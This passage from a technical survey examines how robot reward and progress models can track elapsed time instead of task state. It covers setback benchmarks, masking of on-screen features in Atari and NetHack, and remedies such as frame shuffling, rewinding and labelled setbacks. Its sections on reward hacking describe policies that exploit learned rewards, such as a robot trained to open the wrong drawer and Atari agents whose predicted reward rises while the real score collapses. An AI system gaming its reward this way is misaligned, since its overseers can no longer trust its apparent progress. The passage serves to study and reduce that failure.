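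Adding pauses to the training data didn't solve the problem. On PickXtimes, pauses stopped making a difference, but only because the policy had become worse at counting even without them. Dropping idle frames from memory recovered at least half of the lost successes, but the detector used to find those frames relied on information from the simulator. These experiments were all simulated, with scripted interruptions, so they don't show how often a working robot would be misled.

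Testing a reward model this way would be simpler because no robot has to act. One can repeat a frame of an existing recording for a few seconds and see whether the score rises. Tasks in which duration matters, such as balancing a pole, are an exception.

### Recordings in which the task goes backwards

Pauses show whether a score stays level when the robot makes no progress. A harder test is whether the score falls when the robot undoes its own work. This test requires recordings of real setbacks, with labels marking when they happened.

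Liang and colleagues built such a collection, RRM-Bench-1K. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots of five types attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the mistakes are the policies' own and nobody staged them. To label the task state, Liang and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They divided each task into conditions, such as a certain object being in a certain place, and gave each a rule for when it keeps its credit. A placement that has to last loses its credit if the robot undoes it, while a required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on.
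2. Annotators went through the videos and marked each completion, failed attempt, loss and recovery. Models proposed some of these events, and the annotators checked them and added the ones the models had missed.
3. A program applied the rules to the events and produced a score over time.

A second score, kept for comparison, adds up completed actions and never goes down. The two scores ended at different values in more than a third of the attempts, so it matters a good deal whether a label describes what the robot did or the current state of the task.

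They then ran 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models that can interpret images, and checked whether each predicted a rise or a fall from one second to the next. Of the 17,381 changes in the task state, 1,702 were falls. Falling F1 combines precision $P$, the share of predicted falls that were real, with recall $R$, the share of real falls that the model predicted.

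$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

RoboReward-4B had one of the highest VOCs among specialised models, 0.807, but the lowest falling F1, 0.072. It detected 4.4% of the falls. Robometer-4B, another specialised model, had a VOC of 0.832 and a falling F1 of 0.214. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest falling F1 from a single camera, 0.366, when it saw the whole video in order.

These numbers are low. Since about 10% of the changes were falls, a model that always predicted a fall would have a precision of 0.098, a recall of 1 and a falling F1 of about 0.18. Five of the 18 specialised models that gave a score over time from a single camera did worse.

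However, a low falling F1 doesn't prove that a model follows the clock. RoboReward gives grades from 1 to 5, which are too coarse to register most changes. Its grade stayed the same for 73% of changes, and the benchmark counts an unchanged grade as a miss. Many other specialised models reported too many falls, whereas a model that only followed the clock would report none. The median specialised model reported a fall on a quarter of the occasions when the task was advancing.

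To look at elapsed time more directly, Liang and colleagues picked out the 131 attempts in which the task went backwards at some point or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores correlated more with time than with task state on most of these attempts. Robometer's did so on 75% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%. But the gap between the two correlations was small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. This suggests that many models' scores lean towards time, but it doesn't show that time dominates any of them.

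A robot losing something it had already achieved is the clearest case for telling task state from history, but the benchmark has few examples of this. Only 66 of the 1,702 falls were of this kind, and they all came from seven attempts. Another 863 came at the end of a failed attempt, and 704 followed a drop or a faulty release. Robometer caught 55% of the 66 losses, RoboReward caught none, and VLAC-Cut, which had the best falling F1 of the specialised single-camera models, caught 15%.

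One video shows a robot putting books back on a shelf and then knocking the shelf over, at which point the true score drops to zero. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine models on this video. Five of the scores also dropped almost to zero, and two ended higher than before the shelf fell.

The benchmark also includes 22 videos from cameras that couldn't see the task, so a score that keeps rising on these videos can't come from the task state. When general-purpose models had to choose between "closer" and "further" for each pair of frames, six of the seven chose "closer" at least 55% of the time, but they had no option to say that nothing had changed. Three specialised models weren't limited to those two answers, and 60% to 66% of their score changes were still increases. Their scores may have followed the robot's movements, the passage of time or both.

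More recordings of setbacks are becoming available. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) released 3,156 recordings of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, with 418 marked stretches where something went wrong. Nearly all of these stretches are in the bottle task, and every recording ends in success, so the collection is better suited to testing recovery than lasting failure. After a mistake, the paper's progress labels fall by a fixed rule, never faster than progress had been rising before it. The labels can therefore test whether a score falls, but not whether it falls by the right amount.

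A model can also misjudge the task state without following the clock. *ProgressCompass* describes a robot that had to press the same button eight times. The progress model gave nearly the same value at every press, whereas a model following the clock would have given higher values as time passed. In another task, a model estimated progress at 78% when the robot had inserted one of three tubes. The model may have been following the clock, but it may also have confused one tube with another. When annotators told five progress models which step was under way and where it began on the progress scale, the average error fell by 77% to 82%. When the starting point came from the model's own previous estimate instead, the error fell by 7% to 70%, so for some models much of the improvement had come from the annotators' starting points.

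### Choosing between attempts and training on the score

A reward model that tracks setbacks poorly can still be useful for choosing the best of several finished attempts, which requires only that the final scores be in the right order. Liang and colleagues tested this on 28 tasks whose attempts ended at different levels of completion. The attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one in 85% of the tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice.

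RoboReward was the worst specialised model at detecting falls, but it was good at selecting complete attempts. Of the tenth of attempts it scored highest, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. This shows that it relies on more than the clock, because a model that used only the elapsed share of the video would give every recording the same final score and couldn't tell complete attempts from incomplete ones.

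Training a policy on the score is a more demanding test, because the policy will learn whatever behavior the score overrates. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with the frozen Robometer model as its reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. RoboReward-8B, a larger relative of the model in the benchmark, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

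The effect carried over to a physical robot. The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training. Someone watching only the success rate would have concluded that training was going well.

This shortcut is about objects and not about time, but it escaped the usual accuracy check for a reason that applies to clocks too. Before training, a randomly chosen success had an 85.0% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen failure, which sounds good. Against wrong-drawer failures the chance was only 53.9%, hardly better than a coin toss. These made up about 17% of the failures, and against the rest, in which the robot mostly got nowhere, the chance was about 91%. The overall figure is the weighted average:

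$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Many easy failures in a test set can hide a model's serious confusion about a few difficult ones. Similarly, a test set full of robots that barely move would make a clock-reading model look better than it is if those recordings were also cut short.

Luo and colleagues also worked out when training will make a particular failure more common. If training penalises drift from the initial policy with a strength $\beta$ large enough that the policy changes only a little, the share $p$ of attempts with a certain outcome changes by roughly

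$$\frac{\Delta p}{p} \approx \frac{\bar r_{\text{outcome}} - \bar r_{\text{all}}}{\beta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score before training. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Both outcomes were far above average, so both grew, at the expense of attempts that achieved nothing. It didn't matter that successes scored slightly higher than the wrong-drawer failures.

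Developers can test a reward model before training by letting the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, sorting them by outcome, and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The test's predictions held in all nine studies by Luo and colleagues, who had made seven of the predictions in advance. In the most striking case, a robot had to stack a particular one of two cubes, and the test flagged one of three arrangements as risky. After training, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 69% of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20%, and never did so in the other two.

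The formula is not specific to drawers or cubes. To check a model suspected of reading a clock, one would apply the formula to attempts in which the robot idles until time runs out. This works only if the policy produces some of these attempts before training and someone thinks to separate them from the rest.

To remove what the model was overrating, Luo and colleagues moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting position after each simulated attempt, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. The upper drawer, which was partly open from the start, now appeared in its original position, so the robot got no credit for pulling it further. On the new score, wrong-drawer failures before training averaged 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. With training, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the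 simulator's own reward, and success rose by 14.1 points. The method required a simulator and a list of the objects that mattered, but no new labels.

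## Masking features by hand and the knowledge it takes

Luo and colleagues could correct the drawer reward because they knew which objects were irrelevant. Masking relies on the same kind of knowledge but doesn't need a simulator. The designer overwrites part of the observation with a constant, as Bruce and colleagues did when they replaced NetHack's turn counter with zeros. This is easy to program, but choosing what to overwrite is harder, and researchers working with the same games have made different choices.

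### How to mask a feature

The designer first has to locate the feature. In a video game this is often simple, because a score or timer occupies the same rectangle in every frame. Other signals come from outside the image. In many simulated tasks the episode ends when the agent dies or falls over, so the timing of the endings reveals that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues wanted human judgments to be the only guidance, so they hid the endings and made each game look like one continuous episode.

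The value that replaces a masked feature must be the same whatever the feature's original value. Zeros, a black patch or the game's background colour all work. Blurring is riskier, because a blurred fuel gauge still gets shorter as it empties, and a blurred four-digit number is still wider than a three-digit one. A patch that follows a moving object can also leak information, because its position still shows where the object is.

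The mask must also be the same in training and in use. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found this out by accident in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents learned partly from human demonstrations, and at one point the patch over the score was slightly misaligned between the demonstrations and the agents' own frames. In the games that depended most on demonstrations, the agents' scores fell to zero. Adding noise and regularisation to make the agents more robust only hurt performance. The failure was in the policy, but a reward model trained on masked frames would also receive unfamiliar inputs if someone later misplaced the mask or left it out.

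Finally, the designer has to decide whether to hide the masked features from the policy as well as the reward model. Christiano and colleagues gave both the same masked images. There are good reasons to treat them differently, because the policy has to choose actions and may need features that the reward model doesn't. For example, a fuel gauge may be a poor measure of how well a delivery is going, but the driver needs it to know when to refuel. Hiding a feature from the policy too makes sense if the policy could learn a shortcut from it, as the robot policies that Zhang and An tested did with time stamps.

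### What Atari researchers hid

Games for the Atari 2600 console are a standard test for reinforcement learning, and most of them display a score. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score, but for a different reason than Bruce and colleagues had for hiding the turn counter. The score is the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues wanted the reward model to infer it from what happens in the game instead of reading it from the screen.

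*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) describes T-REX, a method that trains a reward model on 12 recordings of a game, ranked from worst to best, so that better recordings get higher total rewards. The researchers also worried that the network would rely only on the score, and on something as crude as its number of digits. Such a model could rank many recordings correctly and still be nearly useless as a reward, because it would miss an improvement from 1,000 points to 9,000.

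The three teams' appendices list these masks:

| Game | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every game | Score | Score | Score, lives left |
| Beam Rider | Also the number of enemy ships | Nothing more | Also the number of enemy ships, sector number |
| Enduro | Also the speedometer | Nothing more | Also the lower half of the dashboard, which shows the car's place in the race |
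| Seaquest | Nothing more | Nothing more | Also the oxygen meter, number of divers found |
| Hero | Not used | Nothing more | Also the power level, inventory |

It can be hard to decide whether to mask a feature such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest, a submarine game. The meter runs down while the submarine is underwater, so it is a kind of clock. But having enough air is also part of the task, and Christiano and colleagues told their human raters that the submarine shouldn't run out. Brown and colleagues hid the meter without giving a separate reason. They say they apply their masks when the network learns and predicts rewards, and don't mention masking the policy's observations.

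Their way of choosing training examples made numbers that grow during play especially risky. In every game except Enduro, they compared a clip from a better recording with an equally long clip from a worse one, and the clip from the better recording never started earlier than the other. They found this worked better than choosing clips at random, probably because it encourages rewards that rise as the game advances. But it also means that any growing number, such as the sector number in Beam Rider, helps predict which clip is better.

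With these masks, T-REX agents beat their best training recording in seven of eight games. Brown and colleagues don't compare this with a version with the score left visible, so the result doesn't show how much the masks contributed.

They checked which parts of the screen the models used by covering each 3-by-3-pixel patch with the background colour and measuring how much the predicted reward changed. In Enduro, a racing game, the model responded to the other cars and the sides of the road, but also to the odometer, which the mask had left visible. The odometer may be a shortcut that the mask missed, since the distance driven grows with time, but it also reflects speed, which matters in a race. The agent scored about 587 points, against 84 for the best recording, so relying on the odometer evidently didn't ruin the reward.

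The results were worse in Pong, where the model came to prefer long games with no decisive win or loss. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to poor recordings, but the way they scaled the reward may also have contributed. They passed each prediction through a sigmoid, a function whose output is always positive. Every extra step of play therefore earned a positive reward, and masking part of the screen could not have removed that incentive.

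Hiding the score didn't prevent other kinds of reward hacking. When Ibarz and colleagues froze trained reward models and used them to train new agents, the agents learned to exploit the reward models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the actual game score collapsed.

Masking can also remove useful information. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of episodes, as Christiano and colleagues had, and replaced them with a small penalty when a simulated rater gave the judgments. In Seaquest, their agents never learned to come up for air, because the penalty for losing the game was smaller than the gain from extra time shooting enemies. Their agent scored about 500 points, while one trained on the true reward scored 12,400. The missing endings don't explain the whole gap, because the comparisons also failed to convey how much more rescuing divers is worth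 than shooting enemies.

Bruce and colleagues call removing timers common practice in exploration research and cite Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. That paper rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. It estimates how often the agent has seen something like the current screen, $\hat N$, and pays a bonus of

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

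The bonus is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.005 after 100 visits. A running timer could make every screen look new and keep the bonus high wherever the agent went. The effect would probably be smaller, because the estimated visit count carries over between similar screens. In the game Freeway, crossing the road counted as familiar even when the cars were in different places. But Bellemare and colleagues present their method as working from raw pixels, so the Atari reward models are a clearer precedent for masking.

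### What the designer has to know

To mask a shortcut successfully, a designer has to know four things:

1. The feature exists.
2. Where it appears in the observation.
3. The task doesn't depend on it.
4. No leftover proxy remains.

NetHack is close to the ideal case for masking by hand because its turn counter is text in a known place. A list of masks can still go out of date. Bruce and colleagues mention that the counter is visible in the latest version of the learning environment, so a software update may be enough to introduce a shortcut. The same number may also appear in more than one part of the observation. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) counts ten components in the environment's default observation, and a designer who masks the screen has to check any others the model receives.

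The task doesn't depend on the turn counter if the goal is to find the Oracle, but it would if the goal were to win in as few turns as possible.

The hardest part of masking by hand is establishing that no proxy for time remains. The game's score, which Bruce and colleagues left visible, may be one. They consider it a poor measure of progress, but *diff History* calls it a measure of meaningful progress and uses it to evaluate agents. Hiding the score would remove some information about both progress and time, and only retraining without it would show which loss matters more.

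One way to look for leftover proxies is to train a separate network to predict elapsed time from the masked observations, much as Doersch and colleagues tested for lens fringes by predicting a patch's position. A straight-line prediction from a feature whose correlation with elapsed time is $r$ explains $r^2$ of the variation in time, so even an imperfect proxy with a correlation of 0.9 explains 81%. However, the network may also succeed by using legitimate features, such as dungeon level in NetHack, which predicts elapsed time and which a progress model should use.

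Camera scenes are much harder to mask by hand. Suppose a robot clears cups from a table near a window, and its battery light is in view. People may not notice that the shadows move slightly during each recording, but a model of temporal distance can measure the movement because it receives two frames from the same recording. A model that receives one frame at a time can learn only the time of day from the shadows, which helps only if recordings tend to start at the same hour.

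The shadows are hard to mask even once someone has noticed them, because they fall across the cups and the table, and covering them would hide those too. The battery light is easier to cover, although the patch has to move with the robot. The light is irrelevant to clearing the table but would matter if the robot also had to return to its charger in time.

Proxies could remain even after both masks are applied. For example, the arm might slow down as the battery drains, and the wall might get darker as the sun moves. Someone who knows the robot could reasonably mask the battery light by hand, but nobody could list every effect of changing daylight.

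### When the clock belongs in the input

Some tasks depend on time. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent with a fixed deadline should see how much time remains. Otherwise, situations that look identical can have very different futures, and the agent learns a misleading average of them.

In one of their examples, a driver stuck in a queue has to reach an exit before time runs out. At each step, staying in the queue gives a 50% chance of moving up one place. Overtaking gives an 80% chance but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the attempt. Suppose the exit is one place away. With one step left, the driver should overtake, because 80% beats 50%. With two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if necessary:

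$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$$

The second figure is for overtaking immediately and trying again if nothing happens. A driver who can't see the time can't tell when to switch. In Pardo and colleagues' experiment, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to adjust its risks accordingly, while agents that couldn't settled on various worse strategies.

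They also tested 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time to the agent's input as a single number. This improved performance on several of them, especially when the agent valued later rewards as much as immediate ones. In one task, the agent had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. If every balanced step earns one point and rewards lose 1% of their value per step, the expected future reward is about 100 at the start, 63 with 100 steps left and 9.6 with ten left, though the pole may look the same each time. The agent that received the remaining time learned this decline, while the agent that didn't receive it predicted the same value throughout.

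An agent that can see a clock may also learn the wrong behavior if the deadline isn't part of the task. Pardo and colleagues' one-legged hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. That makes sense if only the distance covered by the deadline counts, but the robot would fall if it had to keep going. Many time limits exist only to make training more efficient. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the time limit strongly affects how often an agent reaches its goal, and recommends treating it as an adjustable training setting. For tasks without a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues leave out the clock and have the agent count the reward it would expect after the cut-off. A robot trained this way in 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

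If the deadline is real but varies, the agent needs to know the time remaining, because it can't work that out from the elapsed time alone. *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) presents two methods that let agents adjust to a new time limit without retraining.

These arguments apply to the policy and its estimates of future reward, but the reward model may not need the clock. In the queue example, reaching the exit earns one point no matter when it happens. A designer could therefore hide the clock from the reward model and show it to the policy.

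Bruce and colleagues' suggestion that a timer might help with pole balancing concerns the reward model, but the need for a timer comes from training on temporal distance, not from the task. Christiano and colleagues told raters that the pendulum should point roughly upwards, and a model can learn that from the picture. A timer also gives a sensible reward for balancing only if the episode ends when the pole falls. If someone has hidden the endings, a model that reads the timer will keep rewarding a pole lying on the floor.

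For repeated cycles, a count of completed rounds is better than a clock, because the clock tracks the count only if the pace is steady. A reward model does need the time if it must estimate the chance of meeting a deadline. In the queue example, the chance from one place before the exit is 90% with two steps left and 80% with one, although the road looks the same in both cases.

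## Hiding time from reward models that watch video

A reward model that watches video can often infer how much time has passed from a frame's position in the sequence, because frames usually arrive in order and at regular intervals. Masking part of the picture doesn't remove this cue. Researchers have tried to hide it by changing how the frames reach the model, and they have also changed the labels so that time and progress no longer match.

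### Where the clock hides

Most of these models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information across their inputs. A transformer has little built-in information about the order of its inputs, so designers usually add a position code to each one, a set of numbers that marks it as first, second, third and so on. If a model always receives 16 evenly spaced frames from a complete recording, and each frame's label is the share of the time elapsed, the fourth frame always has the label 4/16, or 0.25. The model can then learn one number for each position code and ignore the pictures.

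A video model may still infer a frame's position when the position codes are left out. Many video models have a causal mask, which lets each frame draw on earlier frames but not later ones, so the number of frames the model can draw on depends on the position. For example, suppose the first frame carries a distinctive mark and the model averages over all the frames so far. The mark makes up half of the average at the second frame, a quarter at the fourth and a sixteenth at the sixteenth, so the model can tell a frame's position from the mark's strength.

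A model that outputs several scores in a row can also use its own earlier scores. If it has just output 10%, 20% and 30%, then 40% is a good guess for the next frame whatever the frame shows.

### A position code for the first frame only

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a progress model for robots that scores a video against a written instruction. The model needs some information about frame order, because a video of pushing can look like a video of pulling played backwards. But if every frame had a position code, the model could predict progress from the codes alone, so ReWiND gives a code only to the first frame. It also trains on clips that run partly backwards, as described below.

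To see what each choice contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the model without it and tested them on 17 simulated tasks that weren't in the training data:

| Version | Rank correlation with time on successful recordings | Ranking of failures, near-successes and successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| With a position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Without rewound clips | 0.69 | 0.56 |

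The last column measures whether the model scores successful attempts above near-successes, and near-successes above failures. A task gets 1 if all three groups are in the right order and 0.5 if two neighbouring groups are swapped.

Adding position codes to every frame made the scores follow time more closely on successful recordings, so anyone judging by that measure would have kept the codes. But they also made the model worse at telling success from failure. Zhang and colleagues think the model had learned to predict rising scores regardless of the input. The evidence that it got worse is thin, because the drop from 0.82 to 0.71 over 17 tasks amounts to about four swaps of neighbouring groups.

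ReWiND's network may still be able to track time by counting frames. It has a causal mask and receives 16 evenly spaced frames, and the position code on the first frame would make counting easy. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test for this.

### Shuffling the frames

A vision-language model is a general-purpose model that accepts both text and images. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used one to estimate progress without extra training. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a description of the task and 30 frames from a robot video, and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame.

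The model tended to give steadily rising percentages for every video when the frames were in their original order, however badly the robot had done. Ma and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this from training on ordered video. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames first, so their position codes no longer indicate when they were recorded. The model's earlier answers also become less useful for predicting the next one, because the next frame could come from anywhere in the video.

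GVL also shows the model the video's real first frame, labelled as the start. Without it, the task could be ambiguous, because the same shuffled frames could show a door opening or closing.

Ma and colleagues tested the shuffling on six simulated two-armed tasks, using attempts by a policy that succeeded about half the time. They calculated the value-order correlation (VOC) for each attempt. Successes and failures had clearly different spreads of VOCs with shuffling, but much the same spread without it. Classifying attempts with a VOC above 0.5 as successes was right 71% of the time, or 75% when the prompt included one worked example.

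VOC is more informative for GVL than for most models because GVL must infer the order of the frames from their content. Frames from a failed attempt are hard to put back in order because movements are repeated and aborted.

Scoring each frame in a separate prompt would hide the order even more thoroughly, but it works badly. On a set of robot recordings where GVL had an average VOC of 0.74, scoring frames separately gave −0.08. The model evidently needs other frames for comparison.

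Shuffling discards the order of events, which some tasks require. If a robot has to stir a pot five times, the frames from the second and fourth rounds look alike, and Ma and colleagues accept that VOC suits such repetitive tasks poorly. Shuffling also leaves clues about time within the frames, so the model can still sort them by a visible wall clock or moving shadow.

### Hiding several clocks at once

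In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how many seconds remain until a task is complete. They used about 3 million clips from more than 7,000 hours of recordings, labelled mainly by their time stamps. For each clip, the model receives eight frames and estimates the time remaining at each one. It also predicts the time between neighbouring frames, which is negative if the later-recorded frame comes first.

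Even with these remedies, the labels still measure time. As with the masked progress model in NetHack, the idea is that a model with no clock has to predict the average time remaining for scenes that look like the current one. A cup lying on the table usually means that much of the task is left, so if a robot drops a cup, the estimate should go up even though the time remaining in that recording keeps falling.

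To make this work, Huang and colleagues tried to close three shortcuts during training.

Eight frames taken three seconds apart might have the labels 21, 18, 15, 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0. A model can learn this regular pattern without understanding the scene. RynnValue therefore samples frames at irregular times, which might give the labels 20, 19, 13, 12, 7, 3, 2 and 0.

**Chronological order.** Half of the training sequences are in random order. The others mostly move forwards but have a 30% chance of jumping back at each step.

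RynnValue keeps the model from basing new estimates on its earlier ones. The model forms each estimate in a group of special slots placed after the frame. With ordinary attention, the slots for the fifth frame could draw on the slots for the first four and continue the trend. RynnValue blocks this connection during training. It also prevents later frames from drawing on earlier slots, since those frames could pass the information along. The slots can still draw on the instruction and all frames up to that point, so the model can still use what happened earlier in the video.

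The ablations tested how well versions of the model ranked finished attempts at the same task by quality, on six sets of recordings outside the training data. The score is Kendall's $\tau_a$, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the share of correct pairs is $(1+\tau_a)/2$.

| Version | Kendall's $\tau_a$ | Pairs in the right order, if there are no ties |
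|---|---:|---:|
| Full model | 0.704 | 85% |
| Estimates can draw on earlier estimates | 0.611 | 81% |
| Evenly spaced frames | 0.207 | 60% |
| No shuffling | 0.159 | 58% |

Shuffling and irregular spacing both seem essential. Restoring either chronological order or regular spacing removed most of the model's ability to rank attempts, even with the other remedies in place. The remaining time cue evidently served as a shortcut. Blocking earlier estimates mattered less, and on one of the six collections the model did slightly better without it.

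The remedies apply only to training. In use, RynnValue receives its frames in chronological order and has an ordinary causal mask, so its estimates can again draw on earlier slots. This improved the rankings from 0.646 to 0.704. A model that couldn't learn the shortcut in training may not use it later, and the earlier slots may carry useful context. But Huang and colleagues point out that the rankings use only the estimate for the last frame. They therefore don't measure whether the model's estimates within a recording are better or whether it responds to setbacks.

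Policies trained with RynnValue also did better on four real robot tasks, with an average success rate of 72.5% after online training, against 52.5% with Robometer. Robometer also learns from comparisons between recordings, but the two models differ in their data, labels and underlying networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the hidden clocks.

### Rewinding the video

Another approach is to change the labels so that they don't always rise with time. If training includes clips in which progress stops or reverses, a model that only counts frames will get some labels wrong. Recordings of successful demonstrations contain few such moments, so ReWiND creates them by rewinding the recordings.

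It plays a clip up to a randomly chosen frame $i$, then plays some of the preceding frames in reverse and drops the rest. If the original clip has $T$ frames, the labels are

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T} \ \text{ up to frame } i, \qquad\text{then}\qquad \frac{i-j}{T} \ \text{ for the } j\text{th rewound frame}$$

Take a clip of ten frames, rewound by four frames after frame 6:

| Place in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
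|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Original label | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Frame after rewinding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Label after rewinding | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The tenth place now has a label of 0.2 instead of 1.0. Suppose half the training clips are unchanged and half are rewound exactly like this. If a model uses only a frame's place, the best it can do is predict the average label, which is 0.6 for each of the last four places. It will be off by 0.4 at the tenth place in every clip. A model that uses what the frames show can get every label right, because frame 4 has the label 0.4 wherever it appears.

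ReWiND rewinds each training video with 80% probability and varies where the rewinding starts and how far it goes. Removing the rewound clips reduced the ranking score from 0.82 to 0.56, equivalent to about nine swaps over the 17 tasks, and did more harm than adding position codes to every frame. The attempts in that test came from policies that were still learning, so the failures actually occurred in the simulation and ran forwards in time.

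*World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) divides each training clip into chunks and keeps, repeats or reverses the frames in each chunk, according to a survey by Liang and colleagues. Repeated frames keep the same label, so the model also learns that progress can stop. But exactly repeated frames are easy to recognise, so a model could learn that a frozen picture means no progress and still predict progress when a robot keeps moving while fumbling for its grip.

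*WARP-RM* (2026) varies the playback speed. If a clip runs at half speed for a while and then at double speed, the model can no longer tell from a frame's position exactly how much of the original recording has passed. But changing the speed alone never makes a label fall, so it can't teach a model what a setback looks like.

Rewinding a clip, repeating its frames or changing its speed does not remove a clock that is visible in the picture. Suppose the ten-frame clip includes a timer that reads 1 in the first frame and 10 in the last. In the rewound clip, the timer still reads 4 whenever frame 4 appears, and the label is still 0.4. A model can therefore get every label right in both the original and the rewound clip by dividing the timer's reading by ten. Rewinding would not have fixed the NetHack progress model, because its clock was on the screen.

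### Setbacks that run forwards

Liang and colleagues also object that rewinding teaches a model to score backward playback lower, when a real setback, such as a dropped object, happens forwards in time.

In the ten-frame example, a model could fit all the labels in the table, before and after rewinding, without using the task state. It would add 0.1 for each frame when the video seems to run forwards and subtract 0.1 when it seems to run backwards. If a robot then dropped a cup, the video would still be running forwards, so the score would keep rising.

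A rewound video can look like a setback. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot picking up a cup, which in reverse resembles a robot dropping it. The resemblance is loose, because in reverse the gripper lowers the cup to the table, opens and moves away. A cup that slips falls much faster and may tip over or roll, and the arm may keep moving as if it still held the cup.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rewinding produces some physically implausible videos, but they argue that this shouldn't matter because such videos won't occur when the model is in use. This answers only part of the objection, because the model will still apply whatever rule it learned from those videos to the ones that do occur.

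Their ablation shows that rewinding helped the model rank real failures, but it doesn't show why. The model may have learned what lost progress looks like, or the rewound clips may have made frame counting unreliable. One test would be to show the model a video of a robot taking cups off a shelf, with the instruction to put them on. Its scores would rise if it only detects that the video is playing forwards, but should not if it follows the state of the task.

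The alternative is to learn from real setbacks. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) introduces ReTVL, a model that uses recordings in which people have marked the robot's retries. According to Liang and colleagues, it learns from preferences between moments around each retry.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses real drops, stalls and recoveries. They point out that repeating or reversing frames can't add failure states that were never in the demonstrations. For example, if no demonstration shows a tipped-over cup, these edits can't produce one.

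Real setbacks are harder to label, because it isn't clear how much progress remains after a cup falls. But there is clearly less than just before the drop. Nie and colleagues therefore ask annotators only to mark the event, a reference moment before it and, if the robot recovers, a moment after it. For a frame during the setback with a predicted progress of $p_t$, the training penalty is

$$\left[\max\left(0,\; p_t - \min(p_{\text{before}},\, p_{\text{after}}) + m\right)\right]^2$$

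where $m$ is a margin. Suppose the model predicts 0.50 before the drop and 0.55 after the recovery, and the margin is 0.1. There is no penalty if the prediction during the setback is 0.40 or lower. A prediction of 0.60 costs $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Ordinary time labels from smooth, successful recordings set the overall scale.

These comparisons also discourage a model from relying on a timer visible in the video. The timer keeps running while the robot picks up a cup it dropped, so a model that relies on it will predict more progress during the setback than before it, and is penalized for that.

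The drawback is that the method needs annotated recordings. Nie and colleagues started from about 100,000 recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol marked events in two passes, people annotated the retained recordings without seeing its labels, and a third party settled disagreements. On 8,146 of the recordings, the model and the annotators agreed on the main event type 87.56% of the time.

In a controlled comparison on four simulated tasks, policies learned better when the reward model combined time labels with these events than when it combined them with preferences between whole recordings. Combining time labels and events also worked better than using either alone. These results support learning from events within a recording, but they don't show how much real events add over rewound clips.

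### How GVL and RynnValue handled real setbacks

Two of these methods can be checked on RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark by Liang and colleagues. Its Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. A model that always predicts a rise gets about 0.47.

Liang and colleagues ran GVL with a much newer model than the original, Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also asked the same model to score the frames in order, and to compare two frames at a time:

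| How Gemini 3.8 Flash received the frames | Real falls detected | Predicted falls that were real | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shuffled (GVL) | 42.2% | 16.7% | 0.240 | 0.528 |
| In order | 19.6% | 68.8% | 0.305 | 0.564 |
| In pairs | 38.4% | 28.7% | 0.329 | 0.621 |

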